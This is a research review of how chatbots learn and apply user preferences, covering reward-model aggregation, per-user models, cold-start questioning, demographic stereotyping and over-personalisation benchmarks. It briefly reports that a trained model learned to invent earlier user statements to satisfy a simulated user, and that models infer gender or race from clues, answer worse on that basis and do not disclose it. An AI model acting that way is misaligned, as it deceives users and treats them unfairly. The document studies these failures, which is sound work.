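A person's choice between answers does not show how strongly they prefer the one they chose. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to anyone else, and one student in five has a low income, then mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 to the average student. But 80% of the choices go against mentioning it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

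The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose the developer adds two padded versions of the detailed answer. The 60% who like brevity rank the brief answer first, the detailed one second and the padded ones last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the padded ones next and the brief one last. The brief answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the detailed one wins 80%, because everyone prefers the detailed answer to the padded versions. The detailed answer now gets the higher score, although 60% of people still prefer the brief one.

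Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are. As a partial remedy, they give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score, and a wide range indicates that people disagree. They tested this on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But a range of scores does not show which side of a disagreement a new user is on.

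*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much value people can lose on average when a chatbot is trained with a single reward model. It describes such a model as serving a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. The paper divides the highest average value a chatbot could provide by the average value the trained chatbot does provide. If each person supplies one comparison, this ratio can reach about β/2 under any training method, where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At β = 10, people could be getting a fifth of the value available to them. The loss grows with β because very reliable choices show which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

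Standard RLHF can do much worse than β/2, with a worst-case ratio that can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to the original model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps the ratio to about β/2 by looking for a mix of answers that is preferred at least half the time in head-to-head comparisons with any other mix. These are worst cases, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Both methods give every user the same mix of answers.

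### A separate description of each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, kept the Bradley-Terry formula but made the score depend on the user:

$$P(a \succ b \mid z)=\frac{e^{r(a,z)}}{e^{r(a,z)}+e^{r(b,z)}}$$

One method describes each person with a short list of numbers, z. A network called an encoder estimates z from a few of that person's choices, along with how uncertain the estimate is. A reward model then uses z to score new answers. Both parts are trained together to predict people's other choices, with a penalty for moving z far from a starting distribution shared by all users. The method needs only a record of which choices came from the same person, not names or ages.

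The team tested the new method on simulated users, some of whom judged answers only by helpfulness and others only by honesty. A standard reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of their choices, no better than chance, while the new method predicted 75%. With four types of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. In simulated robot tasks, the new method needed half as many questions when it chose the most informative ones.

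These users differed far more clearly than real people do, because the researchers had removed pairs of answers on which all of them agreed. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a single reward model for 21 human raters predicted 52.1% of choices. When the raters were split into two groups with a model for each, the models predicted only 53.2% and 52.7%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on people's ratings of personalised answers, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. The trained human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so a better test would ask users to rate the answers written for them.

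Other recent methods try to learn more from a few choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each person's reward function as a weighted mix of several shared ones, so the system has only a few weights to learn for each user. It also learns starting weights that it can quickly adapt to each user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to turn a person's past choices into a written description, which guides the reward model. The user could check this description, unlike a list of numbers.

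### When the default should give way

All these methods need at least a few choices from the user. Suppose 40% of users want detail, so the default answer is brief, and users pick the kind of answer they want 80% of the time. Each choice of a detailed answer multiplies the odds that the user wants detail by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds start at 2 to 3 and rise to 8 to 3 after one such choice and 32 to 3 after two.

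| Choices in favour of detail | 40% of users want detail, choices 80% reliable | 10% want detail, choices 80% reliable | 40% want detail, choices 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| One | 73% | 31% | 50% |
| Two | 91% | 64% | 60% |
| Three | 98% | 88% | 69% |

If an unwanted long answer is as bad as an unwanted short one, the system should switch from the default to long answers when the probability that the user wants them passes 50%. In the first column, one choice is enough. If an unwanted long answer is three times as bad, LookOut's formula puts the threshold at 75%, and the system should wait for a second choice.

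In the second column, the system should keep its default after a user's first choice, even when both mistakes are equally bad. A brief answer already suits 90% of new users, while copying each user's first choice would be right only 80% of the time. In the first column, the default suits only 60%, so copying the first choice is an improvement. The third column shows why a system should be slower to act on weak evidence, such as whether someone read to the end of a long answer.

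In these figures, each choice counts as separate evidence. But if a user chooses a detailed answer twice in one evening, both choices may be due to an exam the next day. The second choice would then add little evidence about what she will want next week.

Tailoring answers to the average user can provide most of the benefit of personalisation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of tailoring answers to medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions for simulated new users. It uses a scale on which a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100. A system that asked users nothing and tailored its answers to the average user scored between 72 and 82 on the four sets of questions. The team's own method, CAPE, asked each user five questions and scored between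 77 and 87. A small Llama model given only an instruction to ask informative questions scored between 18 and 31.

Assuming the average user's preferences worked much better than giving a generic answer because the team had learned those preferences from other users' complete profiles. A developer without such data can only guess what the average user wants. Even when the average score is high, the default may suit some users badly, and asking questions matters most for them.

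CAPE uses the same profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the user's other preferences, and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. In one case, a simulated user rejected a conversational tone, so CAPE asked next about formal definitions, which that user did want. When the team removed these connections between preferences, asking further questions worked barely better than assuming the user had average preferences. Bose and colleagues add that someone with a long history is in effect a new user when a task involves preferences that her earlier chats never revealed.

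### Models that have to ask

Several of the same researchers had earlier tested how well chatbots discover preferences unaided. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) studied "just-in-time" personalisation, in which the model has no history and must ask. The researchers took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests of mathematics, logic, science, factual knowledge and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented people, giving 10,000 cases. Each person cared about only some of the 20 to 25 ways an answer could vary, such as its use of jargon or its warmth, and which ones mattered depended on the problem. The same person might want technical terms when revising for a medical exam and plain language in an emergency.

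The team tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, under three conditions. In the first, the model answered without any information about the person. In the second, it could ask up to five questions before answering, and in the third, it received the person's full list of preferences. A language model played the person and answered only what it was asked. The team then scored how well each answer fitted the person's preferences, giving more weight to those the person cared about most.

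The models could ask up to five questions but asked about 1.5 on average. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the answers they wrote after asking questions fitted the person worse than generic answers did. The models appear to have changed parts of their answers that were already acceptable. The highest score on the same 0-to-100 scale was 40, which Gemini 2.0 Flash got on a set of competition mathematics problems, while o3 scored −50 on a set of logic problems.

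Models that asked more questions generally did better, with a correlation of 0.445. But when the number of questions was fixed at two, four or eight, extra questions improved the fit to users' preferences on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science. Bose and colleagues trained a model by trial and error to ask useful questions, but it asked eight medical users the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model did not change its approach.

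Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the person, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss therefore came from having to satisfy the preferences rather than from asking questions. The loss was largest in competition mathematics, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose.

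These models are now old, and simulated users may tolerate things that real users would not. When Bose and colleagues used a more talkative simulated user, their trained model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

A system can skip asking users what they want when the request itself shows it. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads each request for signs that the user wants a warm or impersonal tone and a concise or thorough answer. It switches on the matching style only if its score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the unmodified model answers. However, the researchers had rewritten the test requests to express a preference, so the results do not show how often ordinary requests contain one.

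### Guessing from a person's group or way of writing

If a system knows something about the user's background, it can start from the average for people like her. Suppose 70% of engineers want detail, compared with 40% of all users. If she is an engineer, the system should start at 70%, and will be right more often than if it ignored her job. If she then chooses a brief answer, the probability that she wants detail falls to 37% and the system switches to brief answers. But if the system wrongly assumes that 90% of engineers want detail, the probability is still 69% after her choice, so an engineer who likes brief answers has to choose one twice before the system switches.

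Language models exaggerate how closely people's political views are tied to their other attitudes. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in answers that models give on people's behalf. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both the gain in accuracy and the stereotyping. The researchers selected 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and gave seven models 55 of its questions. The models answered first with no information about the person and then with a profile listing details such as age, education, occupation and continent. With the profile, five of the seven models gave answers closer to the person's own. The average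 correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The team then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. Another real member's answers would be closer about half the time. With a profile, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers for 80.8% of people, and Qwen2.5-72B's were for 83.2%.

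Caution explains part of this pull towards the group, because someone who knows only a stranger's age and job will do best by guessing near the middle of the group. But caution does not explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers were closer to the group for 69.4% of people even though the profile made those answers less accurate. The group average is a reasonable starting point if the person's own words can easily move the system away from it.

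When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, all seven models stereotyped less, with GPT-5.1's stereotyping rate falling to 32.4%. In a smaller check with 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also moved significantly further from the group average. But less stereotyping did not mean that the models understood the person better. GPT-5.1's correlation with people's own answers was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than with no information.

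Models can still rely on stereotypes when they have a user's conversations to learn from. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on long simulated chat histories that revealed preferences indirectly. The models were less accurate when a person's preference went against the stereotype for their background.

A model can also infer which group a user belongs to from small clues. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which a user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular gender, race, age or social class. They examined the internal workings of three small open models and found that all three inferred traits from these clues, particularly gender and race. In some conversations, an interest such as clothing design led the model to treat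 the user as a woman even though he had said at the start that he was a man.

Such guesses can affect the quality of an answer as well as its style. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots give longer and more detailed answers to users they infer are men. They also cite a study in which suggested neighbourhoods and colleges were a less accurate match for where Black users really live and study than for where white users do. A woman who wants detail may therefore get a brief answer without having mentioned length or gender. She is also unlikely to find out why, since the models in the study of neighbourhoods and colleges did not report using such clues when asked.

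Researchers know less about how people respond to these guesses over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, did not test inferred traits because it instructed its model to use what participants had provided without speculating further about them.

Neplenbroek and colleagues want a model to rely only on what users say about themselves, and to stay neutral about users who say nothing. They found that they could correct a mistaken guess by shifting the model's internal state towards the user's stated identity. A developer has to make this correction, because users don't have access to the model's internals.

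## Assistants that apply a stored preference in the wrong setting

An assistant has correctly recorded that a user enjoys jokes when they chat. She then asks it to write to a tax official about a discrepancy in her return. If the assistant puts jokes in the letter, it is applying a real preference where it is inappropriate, a mistake called over-personalisation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make this mistake.

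The study used ten invented users, each with a memory of about 152 entries. Five entries were preferences about how the assistant should write, modelled on the options in ChatGPT's settings: a role to play, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis or bold type, and a nickname. The rest were facts, such as details of the user's finances. Each model wrote 39 messages for each user, each to a different recipient and with a set task, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord or asking a bank for a loan. DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether each preference had shaped each message, which gave 1,950 judgements per model. It agreed with a human annotator on 89% of a sample of 300.

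Bold type suits the letter to the tax official, but a humorous tone does not. On average, 1.7 of a user's five preferences suit a given message. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applies, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones it applies. Both rates are needed because a model that ignored its memory would have a misapplication rate of 0%, the best possible score, without applying any suitable preferences.

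GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, or about 1.4 per message. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of them, or nearly three per message. Both models applied almost nine in ten of the suitable preferences. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, applied 38% of the unsuitable preferences but only half of the suitable ones. In a message to a tenant-screening company, one model wrote that the applicant's rental history looked "as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". A loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

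All ten models could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so the preferences had not been lost or mixed up. Part of the problem is what a stored preference covers. A user who "prefers responses written in the format of a school newsletter" is describing the assistant's replies to her, and a letter to an immigration officer is arguably not one of those. Another user wanted to be called "Rambo", and the assistant signed his message to an insurance agent with that name.

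### What reasoning and a warning changed

Yoon and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made both models apply more of the suitable preferences, but also more of the unsuitable ones. In one failed case, the model's written reasoning went through the preferences as a checklist, including the newsletter format, the sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker". In a successful case, the model checked whether each preference belonged in an immigration document and dropped those that did not.

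The team then added a warning to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | The same, with the warning | Suitable preferences applied | The same, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
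| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of these four models to the best, so it could evidently identify which preferences were out of place. The original prompt copies a template that OpenAI used in September 2025, which includes the instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Some of the original misapplications may therefore have occurred because the models followed that instruction. Reasoning also started to help once the warning was added. The reasoning version of one Qwen model applied fewer unsuitable preferences and more suitable ones than the non-reasoning version.

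Even with the warning, GPT-5.2 put an unsuitable preference into a message about 0.7 times on average. Developers cannot fix this just by telling a model to use its memory less, because assistants also fail to apply preferences when they should. Many of the 16 systems in *Know It, Act on It* recalled preferences accurately but did not act on them, especially preferences about health and emotions.

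### Using the wording of the request

Most requests to an assistant lack the fairly clear rules that formal letters have. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a test called RPEval from everyday requests. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it concerns music, and the assistant suggests fast tracks.

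For each request, the model had to say whether it should ignore a stored preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time and GPT-5 12%, although the prompt had reminded it to check whether the preference applied. GPT-4.1 was correct 28% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Four models are too few to support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, and the smallest of the four did worst. When a request came with several preferences, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 2%.

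An irrelevant preference can make an answer worse without making it look odd. Feng and colleagues found that models often limited an answer to options that matched the preference when general suggestions would have been just as useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested for the same narrowing by giving models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled the models' suggestions for all 50 people, marked which would be useful to each person, and checked how many of those the person received. Profiles and retrieved memories made this narrowing 41.7% worse on average across 13 models. Users are unlikely to notice because they never see the suggestions the assistant left out.

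The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose, RP-Reasoner, looks for clues in how the user worded her request. It asks how likely she would be to put it this way if she wanted the assistant to apply the preference. In symbols, with i for what she might want, q for her request and m for the stored memories,

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

This is Bayes' rule again. P(i | m) is how plausible the wish is given her memories alone, and P(q | i, m) is how likely she would be to use these words if that were her wish.

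Suppose that 70% of the time when the user wants music, she wants a strong rhythm. If she wanted it now, she would probably mention drums or a beat, so the chance that she would only ask for "something to help me sleep" is 5%. If she wanted calm music, the chance is 40%. The probability that she wants a strong rhythm falls from 70% to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

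The same reasoning applies to the tax letter. Someone who wanted a comic letter to a tax official would almost certainly say so, because that is an unusual thing to want. She would be less likely to mention bold type, particularly if she knows the assistant remembers she likes it. If she mentions neither, the assistant has strong evidence that she doesn't want jokes, but only weak evidence that she doesn't want bold type.

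Feng and colleagues do not trust a language model to supply such probabilities directly, so RP-Reasoner has the model write each possible wish as the user would word it. The model ranks the wishes by how closely that wording matches the real request, then ranks them again by how plausible they are given the memories. RP-Reasoner adds the two ranks and chooses the wish with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. But ranks discard the strength of the evidence. The music example has only two possible wishes, and the two rankings put them in opposite orders. Both wishes therefore total 3, and RP-Reasoner would choose between them at random even though the probabilities clearly favour calm music.

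On RPEval requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner raised the share of answers that handled every preference correctly from 1% to 24%. On problem cases from a large commercial assistant, it raised that share from 48% to 73%. A prompt that only reminded the model to check each preference lowered it to 13%. So although the warning worked very well for formal letters, a similar instruction may not help with everyday requests.

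### Models that judge well and write badly

Models seem to be better at choosing the right answer from a list than at writing one. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference suits only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation she has plenty of credit on her wristband, and in the other she has only enough for coffee from an urn.

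| Model | Chose the right reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both situations | Used the preference in both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

Lu and colleagues scored chosen and written replies differently and left out some written answers, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But even among pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, it used the preference in both written answers at least 72% of the time. When money was short, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list of replies, but when writing freely it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. After a warning in a stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these models, still used the preference in both answers in 54% of pairs, down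 from 71%.

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) investigated where the error arises by testing open models, whose internal workings outsiders can examine, on the formal letters and on RPEval. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the out-of-place preferences in the formal letters when asked only to label each preference "apply" or "suppress". But when asked to write, it used those preferences so heavily that GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave it an average leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

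These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 12% on RPEval, which also tests judgement. Jang and colleagues used other models and merged "support" and "dominate" into a single label, which makes the choice easier. On their version of RPEval, the models rejected 74% to 81% of the out-of-place preferences when the memory stated them explicitly. How well a model appears to judge therefore depends a good deal on the options it is given.

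A model that misuses a preference might fail to detect that it is out of place, might detect this but apply it anyway, or might reach the right decision but produce a response that doesn't follow it. To test the first explanation, Jang and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probes to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones while the model was judging them, then tested the probes on activations from the same model when its task was to write.

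The probes still worked. In the middle and later layers they scored about 0.8 to 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, and the scores fell to about 0.5 when the team shuffled the labels as a check. The information was therefore present when the model had to write, but the model may not have used it. The team found that high probe confidence did not reliably coincide with correct behaviour.

To separate errors in judging preferences from errors in following those judgements, Jang and colleagues asked the models to label each preference and then write the answer in the same reply. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model followed a wrong label more often than it ignored a right one. The labels were often worse than when the models labelled preferences without writing an answer. For example, Ministral-3-8B rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences in the formal letters when it only had to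 judge them, and 19% when it did both.

### A shift towards "apply"

The model might have lost some of its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Alternatively, it might tell them apart as well as before but lean towards "apply". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human decisions, calls the ability sensitivity and the leaning bias. Researchers usually have to work out both from people's answers, but a language model's probabilities can be read directly. Jang and colleagues define a decision score for each preference:

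$$s=\log P(\text{apply})-\log P(\text{suppress})$$

A score of 0 means the model assigns both labels equal probability, and a positive score means it assigns a higher probability to "apply". If the model loses sensitivity, the scores of suitable and unsuitable preferences overlap more. If it becomes biased towards "apply", the scores of both groups rise, but the gap between them remains.

The team measures sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. It measures bias as the average rise in the two groups' scores,

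$$\text{shift}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A^{\text{write}}-\mu_A^{\text{judge}})+(\mu_S^{\text{write}}-\mu_S^{\text{judge}})\right]$$

where μ_A is the mean score of the preferences the model should apply, and μ_S the mean score of those it should suppress. "Judge" means that the prompt asks only for labels. "Write" means that the prompt also asks for an answer afterwards, although the team records the scores before the model writes any of it.

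The instruction to write alone raised the scores in all 12 combinations of model and test. For Ministral-3-8B on the formal letters, the shift was 3.03, which would raise the probability of "apply" from 20% when the model only had to judge to 84%. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the change in sensitivity stayed within a margin that the team had set beforehand from random variation. The bias was much easier to see than any change in sensitivity, though some of the margins were wide enough to hide a modest loss of sensitivity.

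A longer prompt did not explain the shift. When the second step was to print "Task completed." instead of an answer, the scores barely rose and sometimes fell. The instruction's wording did matter for Ministral-3-14B, where removing "apply" and "suppress" from the writing step cut the shift by about a third on two tests and by three-quarters on the third.

### Subtracting one constant

If the scores have risen by a known amount, a developer can subtract it. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift for each model and test from a fifth of the examples, then subtracted it from every score before assigning labels. Subtracting 3.03 has the same effect as raising the probability threshold for applying a preference from 50% to 95%.

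| Model | Shift on the formal letters | Unsuitable preferences rejected before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.03 | 15% | 71% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2.44 | 62% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.26 | 80% | 92% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.17 | 86% | 95% |

Better labels led to smaller improvements in the written answers. On RPEval's explicit preferences, subtraction reduced Ministral-3-8B's leakage score from 5.37 to 4.94 and left Gemma's unchanged at 4.68.

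The constant also depends on the task. Gemma's shift was 5.17 on the formal letters but only 0.30 on RPEval's explicit preferences. If a developer fitted the constant to letters and then used it for everyday requests, a preference that Gemma rated 90% likely to be suitable when it only had to judge would drop to about 6%. The assistant would then leave it out. A general-purpose assistant would therefore have to identify the type of task before it could correct itself.

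Making the decision in a separate call is simpler and worked better. In the first call, the model only labels the preferences. The prompt for the second call contains those labels and the request. The table shows leakage scores out of 10 for the formal letters.

| Model | Writes without labelling | Labels and writes in one reply | Labels in a separate call, then writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
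| Ministral-3-14B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Anyone who can prompt a model can use this method, though it requires an extra call, whereas subtraction requires access to the model's probabilities. The table also complicates the team's explanation, because Gemma had the largest shift, yet most of its leakage disappeared as soon as it had to state its labels, even in the same reply. Failing to make an explicit decision therefore seems to have mattered more than bias for Gemma, while bias mattered more for Ministral-3-8B, which needed the separate call. The separate call helped much less on RPEval, where leakage scores stayed between about 4.5 and 6.2, perhaps because everyday requests give the model fewer clues about what is out of place.

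More reasoning did not have the same effect. When the team raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its leakage score on the letters stayed at about 8.

### Reorganising or filtering the memory

Other fixes change the memories given to the model without changing the model itself. Many assistants put everything they remember into the prompt as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the list under headings such as health, finance and employment. They tested seven models on cases where a memory from one part of a user's life could wrongly affect the response to a request about another.

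| Arrangement of memories | Reduction in intrusions, in percentage points | Failures to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| One list | – | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 5.7 | 24.4% |
| Headings that the sorting model can add to | 8.8 | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar enough to the request | 31.8 | 71.3% |

Sorting takes little work and deletes nothing, but its benefit is modest. Even for DeepSeek V3.2, which gained most from the flexible headings, intrusions fell only from 69% to 55% of cases. The test used about 16 memories per request, so headings might matter more or less in a profile with hundreds of entries. Sorting barely affected flattery, in which an assistant agrees with the user's stored beliefs.

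Filtering by similarity is a poor solution because it removes intrusions mainly by removing memories, including the ones the user needs, as the last row of the table shows. It also cannot solve the coffee problem, since a preference about coffee is similar to a request for coffee whether or not the user can afford it. When Lu and colleagues tested a filter based on relevance to the request, it classified the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. A classifier that distinguished between relevance and use separated the situations about as well as the best models did when they chose from a list.

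Learned gates act earlier, when the system decides what to store. In *Personalize-then-Store*, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that people need different things remembered. Alice develops recipes with her assistant over months and asks about travel only in passing, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and only occasionally wants a recipe. If memory is limited, storing Alice's travel questions may push out something she needs. With simulated users, a perfect gate would have preserved much more of the useful information, but the gates the team tried brought only small gains.

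In *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a gate to decide which facts an assistant should store, based on what happened to facts it stored earlier. A fact counts as useful if the assistant later retrieves it and a language model confirms that it helped. Discarded facts produce no such feedback, so a gate that discards too much could keep making the same mistake indefinitely. To avoid this, the gate adds a bonus to the score of any fact whose usefulness is uncertain, so that it stores some of these facts and gets feedback on them. It starts from patterns in other users' data and adapts to the current user.

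In the longer of two simulated tests, with room for 500 facts, the memory still contained the necessary fact in 56% of the cases where one would have helped when the gate chose what to store. Storing everything and dropping the oldest facts achieved 51%, and a perfect gate achieved 98%. GPT-5-mini, asked to predict which facts would be useful, reached at most 46%, which was worse than storing everything.

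A gate of this kind would not keep jokes out of the tax letter, because the user's taste for jokes is useful in most of her conversations and a good gate would store it. Storage gates can reduce the number of irrelevant facts that reach a prompt, and could help when a preference no longer holds in any setting. But if a preference is valid only in some settings, the assistant has to decide whether to apply it each time it writes.

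### Training on users' own judgements

All these fixes need a standard for when a preference is out of place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes its standard from users. The researchers asked 87 people to supply recent questions from their ChatGPT histories, along with their own memories. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with access to the person's memories and one without. The person then chose between the two answers and was not told to favour the more personal one.

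| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Memory brought no clear benefit overall, though the models differed. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48% to 37%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (60% to 31%). The researchers chose questions where memory substantially changed the answer, so these figures do not represent typical use.

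Automatic judges chose the answer with memory more often than people did. Among the comparisons where people had a strong preference, people chose it 45% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model that had access to the memories chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant to score well with either judge would teach it to use memory more than people want.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the users' choices. A language model scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length, the relevance of the memories and whether an answer assumes more about the user than the evidence supports. The reward model learns a weight w for each feature x, and predicts

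$$P(\text{prefers the answer with memory})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_k w_k x_k\right)}$$

where b is a constant that captures any general leaning for or against memory. It predicted 73% of strong preferences correctly for people whose choices it had not seen. GPT-5.2 got 58% right, and always choosing the answer without memory would have got 55%.

Much of this success has little to do with memory. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, and a version with no memory features still scored 67%. Like any single reward model, the model also applies one set of weights to users with conflicting preferences. The researchers have not yet used it to train an assistant, so it is unknown whether it would teach the assistant when to leave a preference out, or mostly to write longer answers with more headings.

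### Who decides that a preference is out of place

Three of the paper's authors supplied the labels used for the formal letters. Yoon and colleagues began with 49 combinations of recipient and task and dropped ten, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right answer might vary with culture or personal relationships. They also kept only the preferences on which all three annotators agreed, which removed another 5.7%. For example, some annotators thought an unusual layout would make a formal message easier to read, and others thought it inappropriate.

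This makes the results easier to interpret, because three people independently agreed that each unsuitable preference did not belong, and GPT-5.2 still applied 41% of them. But the test cannot show how an assistant should behave in the disputed cases, where a single standard for everyone is hardest to defend. A joke might ease a tense message to an ex-partner or make it worse, and the user has far more information about which is likely than the annotators or the model.

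Everyday requests leave more room for disagreement. People matched RPEval's "ignore" labels 86% of the time. Feng and colleagues relied mainly on four in-house researchers, with help from developers of a commercial assistant, and acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists. In the coffee example, the judge marked Claude Opus 5 down for sending the user to another shop, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might have wanted that advice.

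Users' own judgements also vary over time. When ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. For strong preferences, the figure was 74%. A system that learns from such choices should treat a slight preference as very weak evidence.

Users may also be bad at predicting how a stranger will read a letter. None of the studies asked a tax official or a landlord what they thought of the messages, although the recipient's reaction largely determines whether the user gets what she wants. When the user has said nothing about style, an assistant could reasonably give more weight to what the recipient is likely to expect. It could still write a comic letter if she asks for one.

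The labels "apply" and "suppress" also give every mistake the same weight. Suppose an unwanted joke in the tax letter is nine times as bad as a plain letter where the user would have liked a joke. By LookOut's formula, the assistant should include the joke only if it is more than 90% sure that she wants it. Subtracting the shift found by Jang and colleagues would only return the model to its original threshold of 50%, which is far too low for this letter. If the assistant only drafts the letter, the user can delete the joke before sending it. Agents working without supervision cannot rely on that check, as Yoon and colleagues note, and they cannot take the joke back after sending the letter.

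## Assistants that miss a change in the user's preferences or circumstances

A stored preference can be relevant to the task and still be wrong if the user's tastes or circumstances have changed since the assistant recorded it. What the assistant should do with the old preference depends on the kind of change.

| Kind of preference | Example | What to do with the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
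| Holds only in some contexts | She wants blunt comments on her reports and gentle ones on her poems | Keep it, and store the context with it |
| Fades | She read about cycling every day in spring and rarely does by autumn | Give it less weight as time passes |
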